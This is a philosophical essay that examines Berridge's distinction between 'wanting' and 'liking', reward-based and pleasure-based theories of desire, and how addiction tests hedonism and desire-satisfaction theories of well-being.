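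There is still a case that the students unconsciously "liked" the smile and therefore "wanted" the drink. A smile is not a cue for Kool-Aid, so it is unclear why it would make Kool-Aid more attractive unless it first caused some good reaction. Berridge speculates that a hidden smile could activate "liking" circuits in the nucleus accumbens, which would then send signals to "wanting" circuits. But the experiment measured only "wanting". Filming the students' faces as they sipped, as researchers do with rats, would have tested "liking" more directly.

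Experiments in which drug users work for doses too small to feel have the same limitation, because working for a dose is also pursuit.

Winkielman, Berridge and Sher (2011) maintain in *Emotion, consciousness, and social behavior* that some emotions are truly "unfelt". Anselme and Robinson also think that "liking" works below the level of consciousness, but they concede that nobody has shown a double dissociation between "liking" and conscious liking. That would require cases of "liking" without felt enjoyment and cases of felt enjoyment without "liking". Steiner mentions people with depression who may be an example of felt enjoyment without "liking". Their faces responded much less than usual to sweetness, although they could still rate the taste adequately. But depression can make faces generally less expressive, so the reduced reactions may not mean that they "liked" the taste less.

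### An argument against hedonism

Suppose that "liking" can be unconscious. Someone could then argue against hedonism as follows:

1. Pleasure is "liking".
2. "Liking" can occur without being felt.
3. So pleasure can occur without being felt.
4. Nothing unfelt is good in itself for anyone.
5. So some pleasure is not good in itself for the person who has it.

Hedonists cannot accept this conclusion, so they have to reject a premise or change their theory. They could say that only felt pleasure is good, but a critic will reply that their theory is then about a kind of feeling rather than pleasure as such.

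The evidence for Premise 2 is weaker than it first seems. Decerebrate rats probably feel nothing, but they also cannot learn to gape at a drink that made them ill, and that sort of flexibility is a large part of why licking is taken as a sign of pleasure. Children with hydranencephaly may smile at a familiar voice, but they may well feel something when they do. The students could report their feelings, but what changed in them may have been "wanting". Still, the premise requires only that unfelt "liking" be possible. Berridge traces one route by which a "liking" signal might become conscious, from the accumbens through the ventral pallidum and the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex. It would be surprising if every signal completed such a long route.

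Premise 1 is easier to reject. Berridge himself says that "liking" ordinarily causes conscious pleasure when it activates further brain systems. If so, "liking" is distinct from the pleasure it causes. He also compares unconscious "liking" to unconscious perception, which suggests that it could count as pleasure in its own right. But there is good reason to call unconscious perception of a face "perception", because the person has still picked up information about the face. Whether unconscious "liking" does enough to count as pleasure depends on what pleasure is. Perhaps it does if pleasure is a way of registering that something is good, but it does not if pleasure is a way of feeling.

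The simplest reply for hedonists is to treat "liking" as a cause of pleasure, but this makes the rat experiments less direct evidence about pleasure. A drug that doubles licking would then strengthen one cause of pleasure, and whether the rat enjoys its sugar more would depend on the steps between "liking" and pleasure.

A hedonist could instead reject premise 4 and accept that unfelt pleasure is good for people. Feldman's theory leaves room for this, since he thinks gladness need not involve any feeling. But this implies that Amy could be better off than Twin Amy merely because of an unconscious reaction, which is hard to believe when their days at the amusement park felt exactly the same. If unfelt "liking" counted, a decerebrate rat would also benefit from every squirt of sugar, even if it felt nothing.

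### The experience requirement

Many people accept premise 4 because they think that whatever benefits or harms someone must affect how things feel to that person. Philosophers call this the experience requirement on well-being. Bramble argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* that this requirement is the right motivation for being a hedonist. If he is right, hedonists are not being arbitrary when they count only felt pleasure, because they value pleasure for the difference it makes to experience and unfelt "liking" makes no such difference.

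However, the requirement implies that a life in Nozick's experience machine is as good for the person as a life of real achievement, if the two feel exactly alike. Anyone who thinks the real novelist is better off than the person in the machine has to reject the requirement. So does anyone who thinks you benefit when Parfit's stranger recovers without your knowing.

One argument for the experience requirement is that only beings capable of experience seem to have well-being. Nothing is good or bad for a stone in this sense, and the requirement would explain why. But a desire theorist might instead say that only beings with experiences can have the kind of desires that matter, and that events they never hear about can satisfy those desires. On that view, a being must have experiences to have any well-being, but it need not feel every benefit.

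So there may be no argument for the requirement that would persuade someone who rejects hedonism. But hedonists can still answer the argument from unconscious "liking", because they need only a consistent reason to deny that unfelt states benefit anyone, and the requirement gives them one.

### Unfelt or unnoticed?

The students may also have felt something without noticing it. Unlike an unfelt reaction, an unnoticed feeling adds to what an experience is like, even if the person is not attending to it or cannot pick it out. The experience requirement rules out benefits from unfelt reactions, but it allows unnoticed pleasures to make a life better.

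Haybron's example of unnoticed displeasure is a refrigerator whose whine bothers you before you notice it. For unnoticed pleasure, philosophers cite a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had never thought about the sense of smell before losing it. The patient described the loss as "like being struck blind" and said life lost much of its savour. Perhaps the smells of people, books and the city had been pleasant without the patient noticing.

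Alternatively, the patient may have been someone who would have enjoyed those smells only when paying attention to them. Losing smell would take away that possibility and add the unpleasant experience of missing it. If so, the case shows how much a person can lose without having noticed it before, but it doesn't show that the pleasure was there all along.

Bramble holds that most feelings of pleasure are too faint to notice individually. If so, the hidden smiles could have made the students feel very slightly better without any questionnaire detecting it, and the study would be no evidence of unfelt pleasure. But if hedonists explain every missing report this way, no experiment could count as finding an unfelt pleasure.

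A better test would draw on the way people often notice a refrigerator's hum only when it stops. Experimenters could switch hidden smiles on and off while thirsty people practise noticing any change in how they feel. If practice helped them detect the change by how they felt, they had probably been overlooking a faint feeling. If they never detected it, however long they practised, and the smiles still changed how much they drank, an unfelt reaction would be the better explanation.

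## What a desire is: reward, motivation and anticipated pleasure

Thirsty students poured themselves more of a fruit drink after being shown smiling faces they didn't consciously notice, although they reported feeling no different. Whether they also desired the drink more depends on what a desire is. Someone who desires tea will usually put the kettle on, enjoy the thought of a cup and be pleased when it comes. If the tea is good, she will also be more inclined to make it again. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) describes three main views, on which the essential feature of a desire is that it leads to action, involves pleasure or makes a certain kind of learning possible.

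### Desire as a readiness to act

On the most common view, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". A person can have this disposition without acting on it, as when they crave a mango but the shops are too far away.

This is too simple as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out that a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but does not desire to. Philosophers therefore usually bring in belief:

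A person desires something if and only if they are disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to bring it about.

Even this version seems to count too much as desire. A nervous tennis player may believe that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and the worry may make her serve that way, even though she has no desire to double-fault. Warren Quinn imagines a similar case in which a man turns on every radio he sees, for no reason and with no pleasure.

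The action theory may also leave some desires out. Some people wish they had never been born, which no action could bring about. Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that cannot move or act but care deeply about whether the sun shines. A defender of the theory can call these states wishes instead of desires. But the Weather Watchers' longing for sun seems much like a farmer's longing for rain, which most people would call a desire.

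If the action theory is right, the students probably desired the drink more, since they were more ready to pour it. Anything that makes a rat work harder for sugar would also strengthen its desire for sugar, whether or not the rat enjoys the sugar more.

### Desire as what makes something a reward

Timothy Schroeder's 2004 book and *In Praise of Desire* (2014), which he wrote with Nomy Arpaly, treat desire roughly as chemists treated water. People could recognise water by its familiar effects long before they knew what it was. Desires also have familiar effects, so Schroeder looks for whatever in the brain causes those effects, and he thinks it is the dopamine-releasing reward system.

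According to the reward theory, to desire something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward, in a technical sense of "reward". A thing is a reward for an animal if perceiving it or thinking of it drives a kind of unconscious learning that makes the animal more likely to repeat what it just did. In one of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples, Juan, a beginner at dancing, keeps time with his partner as he steps back, and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a signal that reinforces the step, then he desires the smile or something it indicates, such as his partner's approval. He still has this desire when he is asleep, because it is a lasting arrangement in his brain.

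On this theory, the learning signal is the reward prediction error. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, gives the example of Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea revolting. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, and she loves them. Suppose that frog legs give her 6 units of reward, that her brain at first predicts none, and that after each meal it corrects its prediction by half the error:

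| Meal | Predicted reward | Received reward | Error (received minus predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Second | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6 | +1.5 |

Arpaly and Schroeder identify a desire with a state on the received side, where frog legs count for 6 at every meal. A desire cannot be the error itself, because the error shrinks towards zero as Marge learns what to expect. If it were, she would stop desiring frog legs once she was used to them.

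One advantage of the reward theory is that it allows a desire to stay equally strong while its effects vary. A sleepy parent does less for a child than a wide-awake one but does not care less about the child. However, the theory also implies that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them or being disposed to do anything about them, as long as the thought of them drove the right sort of learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire notes that this can be hard to accept.

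### Predicted or received reward?

The reward theory also implies that Marge desired frog legs before she had tasted them, when the thought of them revolted her. Pober contrasts her with Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a boy. Years later, Homer buys one and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. If he received no reward, the theory implies that he did not desire the bar.

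Arpaly and Schroeder could say that Marge had always desired a certain taste without knowing that frog legs had it, while Homer desired a taste that he wrongly believed the bar would give him. Pober accepts that this is coherent, but thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge came to want frog legs only after she tried them. He therefore proposes a revised reward theory, on which to desire something is for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding. This prediction is not a belief. Homer's watering mouth is a sign of the prediction, which could conflict with what he believed about the bar.

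Pober argues mainly from timing. A desire has to get someone moving before they have what they desire. The predicted side responds as soon as a cue appears, early enough to cause the pursuit, whereas the received side responds only once the thing arrives. This is a good reason to think that predictions are the more immediate cause of action, but it is less clear that they are the desire. Marge's brain learned to predict a reward from frog legs because they had been rewarding, so Arpaly and Schroeder could say that her desire works by producing the prediction.

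They raise their own objection, which is that desires, unlike predictions, cannot be true or false. Pober replies that someone can both believe and desire that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The two states represent the same thing but differ in what the person should do about it. If the day turns out cloudy, she should give up the belief, but she has no similar reason to give up the desire. If she had a machine that controlled the weather, she should use it.

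The two versions differ most on addiction. Suppose a dose gives a user 3 units of reward but her brain predicts 10. Ordinarily, an error of −7 would lower the prediction. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, drugs interfere with this correction by flooding the system with dopamine, so the prediction stays too high. They would say that the user's desire has a strength of 3 and that the rest of the force behind her behaviour is not desire. Pober would say that her desire has a strength of 10. A desire theorist who gives stronger desires more weight needs to know which number to use.

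Arpaly and Schroeder use their version to explain why addiction partly excuses what people do. Someone who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine seems a little less blameworthy than someone who does it to watch a football match. On their view, the user's behaviour makes her desire for the drug look stronger than it is. A review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a craving is just what a strong desire is like when it goes unsatisfied, so there is no reason to think the desire is weaker than the craving. The review suggests a different excuse: the desire is so strong that it overwhelms the person's self-control.

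### Does the reward system do what the theory requires?

Both versions depend on a contested account of the brain. Pober acknowledges that he is translating Berridge and Robinson's findings about addiction into a framework they reject. Berridge thinks these dopamine circuits make cues attractive rather than compute predicted and received reward. If so, a drug user's brain might correctly predict a disappointing dose while she "wants" it intensely, leaving no prediction of 10 for Pober to call a desire.

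Pober replies that, as far as he knows, nobody has challenged the idea that the brain predicts reward, and he leaves open where it does so. But his theory also requires those predictions to drive pursuit. The salt experiment makes this doubtful, because salt-deprived rats went straight to a lever that had only ever predicted a disgusting taste. In Pober's description of the reward system, signals about the body's state affect only the calculation of received reward, so the lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats tasted salt again. He could let those signals affect the predictions too, but these predictions would then be much closer to incentive salience.

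Someone who follows Schroeder's method might conclude that desire is incentive salience, but considered wishes may not exert the pull that incentive salience does. The review of Arpaly and Schroeder's book suggests that there may be two kinds of desire, one belonging to the reward system and one arising from judgments about what would be best. People with Parkinson's disease lose motivation as they lose dopamine, but this may mean only that both kinds of desire need dopamine to lead to action.

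Leonard Katz, who reviewed Schroeder's 2004 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that the theory is about desire. A reward in everyday speech is something a person has earned or worked for, while in psychology it is whatever reinforces behaviour. Katz thinks Schroeder moves from one sense to the other in arguing that learning theory explains reward, that a reward is something one desires, and that learning theory therefore explains desire.

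Katz also objects to Schroeder's account of hunger. Schroeder holds that basic desires are stable. Because appetite comes and goes, he concludes that people desire food only as a means to keeping their blood sugar and other bodily levels in balance. As Katz says, this is a strange description of a hungry child reaching for a bread roll. The child wants the roll itself, even though hunger may have evolved to keep the body in balance.

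Katz also has doubts about the dopamine signal. It is a poor basis for saying exactly what an animal desires, because it responds to novelty and uncertainty as well as to reward. He also cites a finding that 14 percent of midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain, at least when the animal might be able to control them.

### Desire as pleasure in a prospect

Schroeder rejected pleasure-based theories of desire partly because he thought mild depression weakens pleasure more than desire. Katz replies that Schroeder overlooked the best of these theories, which concern the pleasure people take now in the thought of something rather than the pleasure they will feel when they get it.

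Smithies argues in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* that to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in it when you imagine it or displeasure when you imagine it not happening. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, for example, Helena longs for Demetrius to love her. She takes pleasure in the love she imagines, and it pains her that he does not love her.

Smithies uses the example of Charlotte to explain why the theory refers to imagining. Charlotte wants to watch an obscure sport again but would lose all interest if she learned that she was going to watch it. She is not disposed to be pleased when her desire comes true, but the thought of watching the sport pleases her.

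The theory fits the way people usually find out what they want. Someone offered another glass of wine can imagine drinking it and notice whether the idea appeals to her. She does not have to infer what she wants from her behaviour, as she would have to do with a stranger. The theory also implies that the Weather Watchers can have desires. Smithies adapts a further case from David Lewis, in which a man holds his hand over a flame and feels the pain that anyone would feel, but an abnormality in his mind makes the pain drive him to keep his hand there. The theory implies that he wants the pain to stop, which seems right even though nothing he does would suggest it.

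Many people enjoy imagining that they have left their job and family to live alone in the woods. Smithies accepts that they have some desire to do it, though a much weaker one than their desire to stay. But suppose a man walks for miles in the heat to buy beer and takes no pleasure in the walk or the thought of it. According to Smithies, he does not want to walk, but does so because he wants beer and believes there is no other way to get it. People do talk like this ("I don't want to go, but I have to"), but his view means giving up the popular idea that every action comes from a desire to do it.

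Smithies thinks his theory is compatible with the dopamine experiments. Rats with extra dopamine pursue sugar more eagerly without enjoying it more, and he says they are probably motivated to get it without taking pleasure in the prospect. If so, their extra eagerness is not extra desire. This may be right, but the experiments do not show it, because experimenters counted how often the rats licked when they tasted sugar, not when they were expecting it. In the salt experiment, most rats licked at the sight of the lever before any salt came, which suggests that a prospect can be pleasant to a rat. A better test would be to film rats on amphetamine when a cue for sugar appears.

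According to Smithies, an animal that can enjoy things but cannot imagine them would have no desires. A desire-satisfaction theory would then imply that nothing is good or bad for such an animal, however much it suffers. Smithies takes this as a reason to reject theories of well-being that count only desires.

Carruthers holds a similar theory but says more about how desires form. When someone considers an action, brain networks that assign value respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and that response becomes part of the representation of the outcome. On this theory, a desire is a representation with pleasure built into it.

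Carruthers thinks pleasure itself is a perception-like representation of how good something is, where "good" ultimately means good for survival and reproduction. A desire can therefore be mistaken, much as Homer's was. Unlike Smithies, Carruthers thinks the pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut signals to the brain that it has received sugar or fat.

Carruthers also distinguishes this pleasure from an automatic urge to act, which is another component of desire. The urge affects decisions only indirectly, because resisting it can take effort and be unpleasant. It seems much like "wanting". If the urge can grow without the pleasure growing too, a drug user could feel driven towards a dose that no longer seemed especially good to her, and Carruthers's theory would accommodate both facts.

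### Does pleasure ultimately move everyone?

Berridge has used the separation of "wanting" from "liking" to argue against motivational hedonism. If "wanting" can drive someone towards a thing that gives them little pleasure, something other than pleasure appears to motivate them.

In *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together*, Schroeder (2014) agrees that motivational hedonism is false but thinks Berridge's arguments need help from philosophical principles. They may need it because motivational hedonism is about the pleasure people hope for, not the pleasure they get. A gambler who expected a thrill but didn't feel one was still seeking it.

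Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, describes cases that come closer to a refutation. Some patients with Parkinson's disease compulsively take more of their medication although they do not greatly enjoy it, and they may realise this. But Berridge told Garson he knew of no well-documented case of someone strongly desiring something they believed would bring no pleasure at all. A hedonist can add that craving is unpleasant, so even someone who expects no enjoyment may be seeking relief. The wish for relief could explain why people act on a craving, but not why the craving arose.

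Even a perfect case would not by itself refute motivational hedonism. The theory is about people's ultimate ends, and a hedonist could say that "wanting" moves people as a tic does, without giving them an end. To rule this out, a critic needs a principle about what counts as an end. One candidate is that people have something as an end if they plan for it and change their plans when they meet obstacles. When a drug user borrows money, crosses the city and looks for another dealer after the first has sold out, this behaviour is clearly not a tic.

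Garson thinks the debate has failed to distinguish two kinds of motivational hedonism. According to *inferential* hedonism, people want things other than pleasure only because they believe those things will bring them pleasure. According to *reinforcement* hedonism, people can want anything for its own sake, including another person's happiness, but such a desire lasts only if it is in fact associated with pleasure. The pleasure may come from just imagining what one desires, so a celibate monk could keep desiring sex all his life.

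Garson endorses an argument against inferential hedonism by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. Natural selection could have made parents want their children to do well for the children's own sake, or it could have made them want only their own pleasure and believe that looking after children provides it. Parents of the second sort would be less reliable, because they would stop caring for a child if they lost that belief. Stephen Stich replies that the belief might be so firmly held that no number of sleepless nights could change it. Garson answers that a more complicated design still has more ways to go wrong. The argument gives some support to altruism, but evolution does not always produce the most reliable design.

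Garson finds support for reinforcement hedonism in Anthony Dickinson's work. Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it ill some hours later. The rat sought sugar water again at the next opportunity and lost interest only after it tasted the drink and immediately felt sick. Dickinson concludes that feelings such as nausea keep an animal's goals in line with its bodily needs. On this view, pleasure changes what an animal pursues, but the animal need not be pursuing pleasure. Garson concedes that an inferential hedonist could also explain the result.

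The weakest part of reinforcement hedonism is its claim that only pleasure sustains desires. Garson admits that he cannot rule out other ways of sustaining a desire, and addiction seems to involve one, since cravings can outlast most of the pleasure of the drug. An inferential hedonist can say that the user mistakenly expects to enjoy the next dose, but a reinforcement hedonist needs some actual pleasure to keep the craving going. Imagining the dose might provide that pleasure, but it would be surprising if it were always enough.

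### Room for altruism

Theories that build pleasure into desire may seem to imply motivational hedonism. There is good evidence that when people weigh very different things in a decision, such as the taste of honey and the pain of bee stings, they compare how pleasant or unpleasant each prospect seems. If a rescuer saves a stranger because that prospect is the most pleasant, it may look as though the rescuer is really after the pleasure.

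In *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), a short account of his own book, Carruthers accepts that pleasure is the common currency of decisions but rejects this conclusion. He argues that the rescuer's pleasure represents *saving the stranger* as good, rather than the rescuer's future feelings, so the rescuer can be acting for the stranger's sake. The library summary of *Human Motives* (2024) describes the book as supporting a form of motivational hedonism that leaves room for altruism, but Carruthers says he set out to refute motivational hedonism. His description is more accurate, since on his view pleasure is involved in every choice but is not always the aim.

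The publisher's description of the book, quoted by the bookseller Akademika, adds that motivational hedonism would follow if pleasure were instead an intrinsically good property of experience. That doesn't seem to follow, because pleasure, whatever it is, can lead someone to choose an option without being their goal. If the rescuer wanted only the pleasure of imagining the rescue, it would be easier to stay on the bank and keep imagining it.

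### Why hedonism about well-being could survive

If a soldier gives up her life because she ultimately wants her comrades to live, motivational hedonism is false, and hedonists cannot use it to argue that only pleasure is good. But hedonism about well-being could still be true, and there are other arguments for it.

A critic can refute hedonism itself only by showing that something other than pleasure is good for the soldier. Her desire for her comrades to live shows this only if getting what we ultimately want is good for us, which desire theorists believe and hedonists deny. A hedonist can say that she wanted something admirable that did her no good.

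Hedonists even have a reason to hope that motivational hedonism is false. Sidgwick discussed the paradox of hedonism, which is that people who aim at pleasure often get less of it than if they had aimed at something else. A man who plays the piano only for enjoyment may keep checking whether he is enjoying himself, and so get less absorbed in the music than someone who cares about it. If the paradox is real, people who want things other than pleasure for their own sake will often have better lives by the hedonist's standard.

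## Addiction as a test of desire-satisfaction theories

The simplest desire theory implies that each dose benefits the woman with the syringe, although she hardly enjoys it any more. How serious this problem is depends partly on exactly what she wants. If she takes the drug only to stop feeling ill, she wants relief, and most people would agree that relief is good for her.

### How drugs could increase "wanting"

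For much of the twentieth century, researchers usually explained addiction by saying that people start taking a drug for pleasure and keep taking it to avoid withdrawal. But nicotine is addictive without being strongly pleasant, cocaine causes only mild withdrawal, and many people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. In 1993 Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed incentive-sensitization theory to explain these facts.

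The theory builds on a discovery about repeated drug use. Tolerance weakens some effects of a drug, but other effects grow. A rat that receives amphetamine at intervals becomes more active after each dose, and its brain releases more dopamine. Researchers call this sensitization. The theory has four steps:

1. Repeated drug use, especially in binges with breaks between them, makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive.
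2. This change lasts for months or years after the last dose.
3. Dopamine produces "wanting" but not "liking".
4. So these people come to "want" the drug more and more, above all when they meet a cue for it, whether or not they like it any more than before.

Cindy Wyvell tested part of this in rats, as Holton and Berridge (2014) describe in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*. She gave the rats amphetamine and then kept them off it for ten days. When they met a cue for sugar, they pressed a lever twice as often as rats that had never had the drug.

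While a person is still taking a drug, tolerance and withdrawal often hide sensitization. According to Berridge, tolerance and withdrawal fade once the person stops, but craving grows over the first weeks of abstinence. Craving also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette until near the end of a long flight.

The theory does not require pleasure to fade. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. The woman with the syringe is therefore an extreme case.

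Brain scans are harder to interpret. Some have found unusually weak dopamine responses in people with addictions, which seems to contradict the theory. Robinson and Berridge attribute this to the setting, since people do not expect to take drugs in a laboratory. Cocaine users showed heightened responses in a study that let them prepare the drug with their usual equipment, but not in a study without it. The explanation is plausible, but it could also be used to dismiss scans that count against the theory.

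### Compulsions in treated Parkinson's disease

Treatment for Parkinson's disease is closer to an experiment, because doctors increase patients' dopamine activity to help them move. Untreated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. On medication, some develop strong new urges to gamble, shop, binge on food or seek sex. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German clinical guideline, cites a survey of more than 3,000 patients in which 14 percent had such a disorder. In a French study of patients on dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly, 46 percent developed one within five years.

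Some patients crave the medication itself, a condition called dopamine dysregulation syndrome. They take far more than their doctors prescribe, and may visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. In one study that Robinson and Berridge cite, the more dopamine a dose of levodopa released in these patients' brains, the more they said they wanted the drug, but they did not say they liked it more.

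The patients often give a different explanation. According to *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, they say they take extra doses to avoid the anxiety, low mood and fear that come when the medication wears off. This sounds like a desire for relief, though relief cannot be the whole explanation if, as Robinson and Berridge say, the craving can continue or even intensify just after a dose.

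Pleasure may also play some part in these behaviours. *Non-Motor Symptoms*, a 2025 review, suggests that joy and gratification may start them and that habit and compulsion then keep them going. It adds that the behaviours sometimes occur in untreated patients. There is good evidence that dopamine drugs can give people powerful new desires, but weaker evidence that those desires have nothing to do with enjoyment.

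### Working for doses too small to feel

The psychologist Marian Fischman let experienced cocaine users choose between two buttons, each of which delivered an injection. Robinson and Berridge recount that on one day the choice was between salt water and a dose of cocaine so low that the users reported no effect and instruments detected no change in their heart or blood pressure. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. Fischman said they often insisted "that they were sampling equally" from the two.

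In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991) had five former heroin users press a lever 3,000 times for each injection. The volunteers could earn one injection each weekday, and the dose stayed the same for a week. A placebo did not keep them working. A dose of 3.75 milligrams of morphine kept four of the five working, although they reported no more effect from it than from the placebo. They reported liking the drug and identified it as "dope" only at the highest dose, 30 milligrams.

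Five people is a small sample, and the questionnaires could have missed a faint pleasure. But a pleasure too faint to report seems unlikely to explain 3,000 presses.

It is less clear that Fischman's volunteers *desired* the low dose. The usual theory of action ties desire to belief, and the volunteers believed that neither button gave them cocaine. A desire theorist who counts their unconscious preference as a desire anyway would have to say that they benefited from injections they could not feel and thought were salt water.

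### Other explanations of addiction

Researchers disagree about what drives addiction, and their explanations imply different desires:

| Explanation | Why the person takes the drug | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | Withdrawal or other distress | An end to the distress |
| Habit | A familiar situation sets off the action | Perhaps nothing at that moment |
| Impaired control | The frontal cortex fails to restrain an urge | The drug, though perhaps not unusually strongly |
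| Goal-directed choice | The drug seems worth its costs, especially when the person feels bad | The drug's effects |
| Mistaken learning | The brain overestimates how good the drug will be | Pleasure |
| Incentive sensitization | Cues trigger intense "wanting" | The drug itself |

Hogarth's *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (2020) defends the fourth explanation, which predicts that people with addictions will respond to incentives, and they often do. Holton and Berridge point out that airline pilots and anaesthetists who will lose their jobs if they fail a drug test are remarkably good at giving up drugs. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster offered volunteers money as an alternative to morphine. Raising the offer to $2 made the volunteers work less for the lowest dose that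 had kept them working, but no less for the highest dose.

These findings count against the view that drug users are helpless, but they don't rule out sensitization, because someone can strongly desire a drug and still act on a stronger desire. Relief explains well why people keep using a drug during withdrawal, but it explains less well why they relapse after feeling well for months.

Habit explains some lapses. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie was once telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie had just lit a cigarette. But habit cannot explain the planning that goes into getting drugs. Robinson and Berridge accept that poor self-control contributes to addiction, but they think there must first be an unusually strong urge that needs controlling.

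Several of these explanations may be true of the same person on different days. The hardest case for desire theorists is the last one in the table, in which someone wants the drug for its own sake and not for pleasure or relief.

### Parfit's argument

Parfit's drug, which you crave every morning and receive for life, isolates a desire of this kind. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, quotes the full version, in which the desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful. Going without for more than an hour would be very painful, but you never have to, and you otherwise live as you do now. The argument is then:

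1. Every desire you satisfy makes your life go better, and stronger desires count for more.
2. The drug gives you an extra, very strong desire each day, which you satisfy, and changes nothing else.
3. So the drug makes your life go better.

Parfit finds the conclusion implausible and therefore rejects the first premise.

Parfit's stipulations exclude the pleasures and harms of real drugs. Real cravings are also harder to satisfy. Parfit's injection satisfies the craving until the next morning, whereas a small dose of cocaine makes people crave more. If each dose satisfies one desire and creates another, even the simplest desire theory may not count a binge as much of a benefit.

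Parfit's case has a weakness of its own. You might want the injection only to avoid the pain of going without, in which case it would satisfy only your ordinary desire to avoid pain. For the case to work, we have to suppose that you would want the injection even if missing it did not hurt. Incentive-sensitization theory makes that easier to believe.

Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated each rat's amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever it came across a metal rod that gave mild electric shocks. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept coming back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. If wanting something is enough to make it good for you, then each shock did these rats some good, whatever harm the pain did them.

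### Blaming the desires that addiction frustrates

One reply is that satisfying a craving is good in itself but usually bad overall. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, gives the example of a thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river. Quenching his thirst is good for him, but the illness that follows frustrates so many other desires that he would have been better off if he had stayed thirsty.

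Most real addictions fit this pattern, but a strong craving can outweigh many other desires. In Heathwood's version of the theory, a satisfied desire adds its strength to a person's well-being and a frustrated desire subtracts it. Suppose a woman's craving for a dose has a strength of 10 and her desire to stay off the drug has a strength of 4. If she takes the dose, her score is 10 − 4 = 6. If she resists, it is 4 − 10 = −6. The theory implies that she is better off taking the dose unless it frustrates other desires with a total strength of more than 12. Over the years it may well do so, for example if she loses her job or her marriage because of the drug. But if her craving were twice as strong, the losses would have to be even greater for the dose to be bad for her.

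The reply does not help with Parfit's case, because the drug in that example frustrates no other desires. Heathwood says in a footnote that he cannot discuss the case there.

### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit himself suggests counting only global preferences, which are about a part of one's life considered as a whole, or about one's whole life. You would probably prefer a life without the injections, even though it would contain fewer satisfied desires. The woman who wishes she could stop also has a global preference, and her craving for today's dose does not count against it because the craving is not global.

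Heathwood objects that people can have global preferences for lives that are worse for them. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you divert it onto the track where you are standing. You preferred this outcome, but it was surely not the best one *for you*. A theory that adds up all your desires can explain why, since by dying you lose everything you would have gone on to want and get. But adding up desires also makes Parfit's drug seem beneficial, a problem that the global version avoids.

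Another of Heathwood's cases suggests that desire theorists cannot ignore cravings. A man gives up smoking and has intense cravings almost constantly for a month. All month he most wants not to smoke, and he succeeds. He would still call the month very difficult, and it seems to have been bad for him. A desire theorist who gives his cravings no weight will struggle to explain why. The obvious explanation is that the cravings were unpleasant and he wanted them to stop, but a global theory leaves out everyday desires of that kind.

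### What an informed person would want

Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. This works well for someone who tries heroin because he thinks he could never become addicted. It also works for a variation on the smoker's case in which he dies of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month. If he had known this, he would have had no reason to give up smoking, so the theory correctly implies that quitting did him no good.

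Parfit's addict, though, knows all about the drug. More information would remove the desire only if it depended on a mistake, and Holton and Berridge argue that cravings do not depend on beliefs in this way. If you decide that St Petersburg is too Western to be worth visiting, your wish to go there will fade. But someone can regard a drug as "nasty, damaging, and worthless in every respect" and crave it just as much.

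They explain this by describing how an animal might learn what to eat. It could form beliefs about which foods are good for it and want those foods as a result, or it could adjust its desires directly, without the beliefs. Suppose it has eaten two strawberries, worth 4 and 6 to it, an average of 5. The next one is worth 8, which is 3 above the average. Dividing this difference by the three strawberries it has now eaten gives a signal of +1, which raises both the average and the animal's desire for strawberries to 6. The signal contains no information about its source, so the animal's brain attaches it to whatever the animal is eating at the time.

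Holton and Berridge think that dopamine is this signal. A drug that releases dopamine directly would produce the signal without providing any benefit. Each dose would then increase the desire for the drug by the same amount, say 5, even if the drug was worth nothing. The process doesn't involve a belief, so there would be no false belief to correct.

Addictive cravings do not make people helpless. William James quoted an alcoholic who said he would walk in front of a firing cannon to get at a keg of rum. Holton and Berridge reply that people would go around the cannon or wait for a lull in the firing. In their view, a craving leads straight to action unless self-control stops it, rather than being weighed against other considerations, and self-control is tiring. A woman might resist a hundred times and then relapse, so her taking the drug is poor evidence that she thinks it best.

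Desire theorists could exclude cravings by requiring more than that a desire be informed. Perhaps they should count only desires that would go away if the person judged their objects worthless. But then the person's judgement of what is worthwhile determines what is good for them, and their desires play little part.

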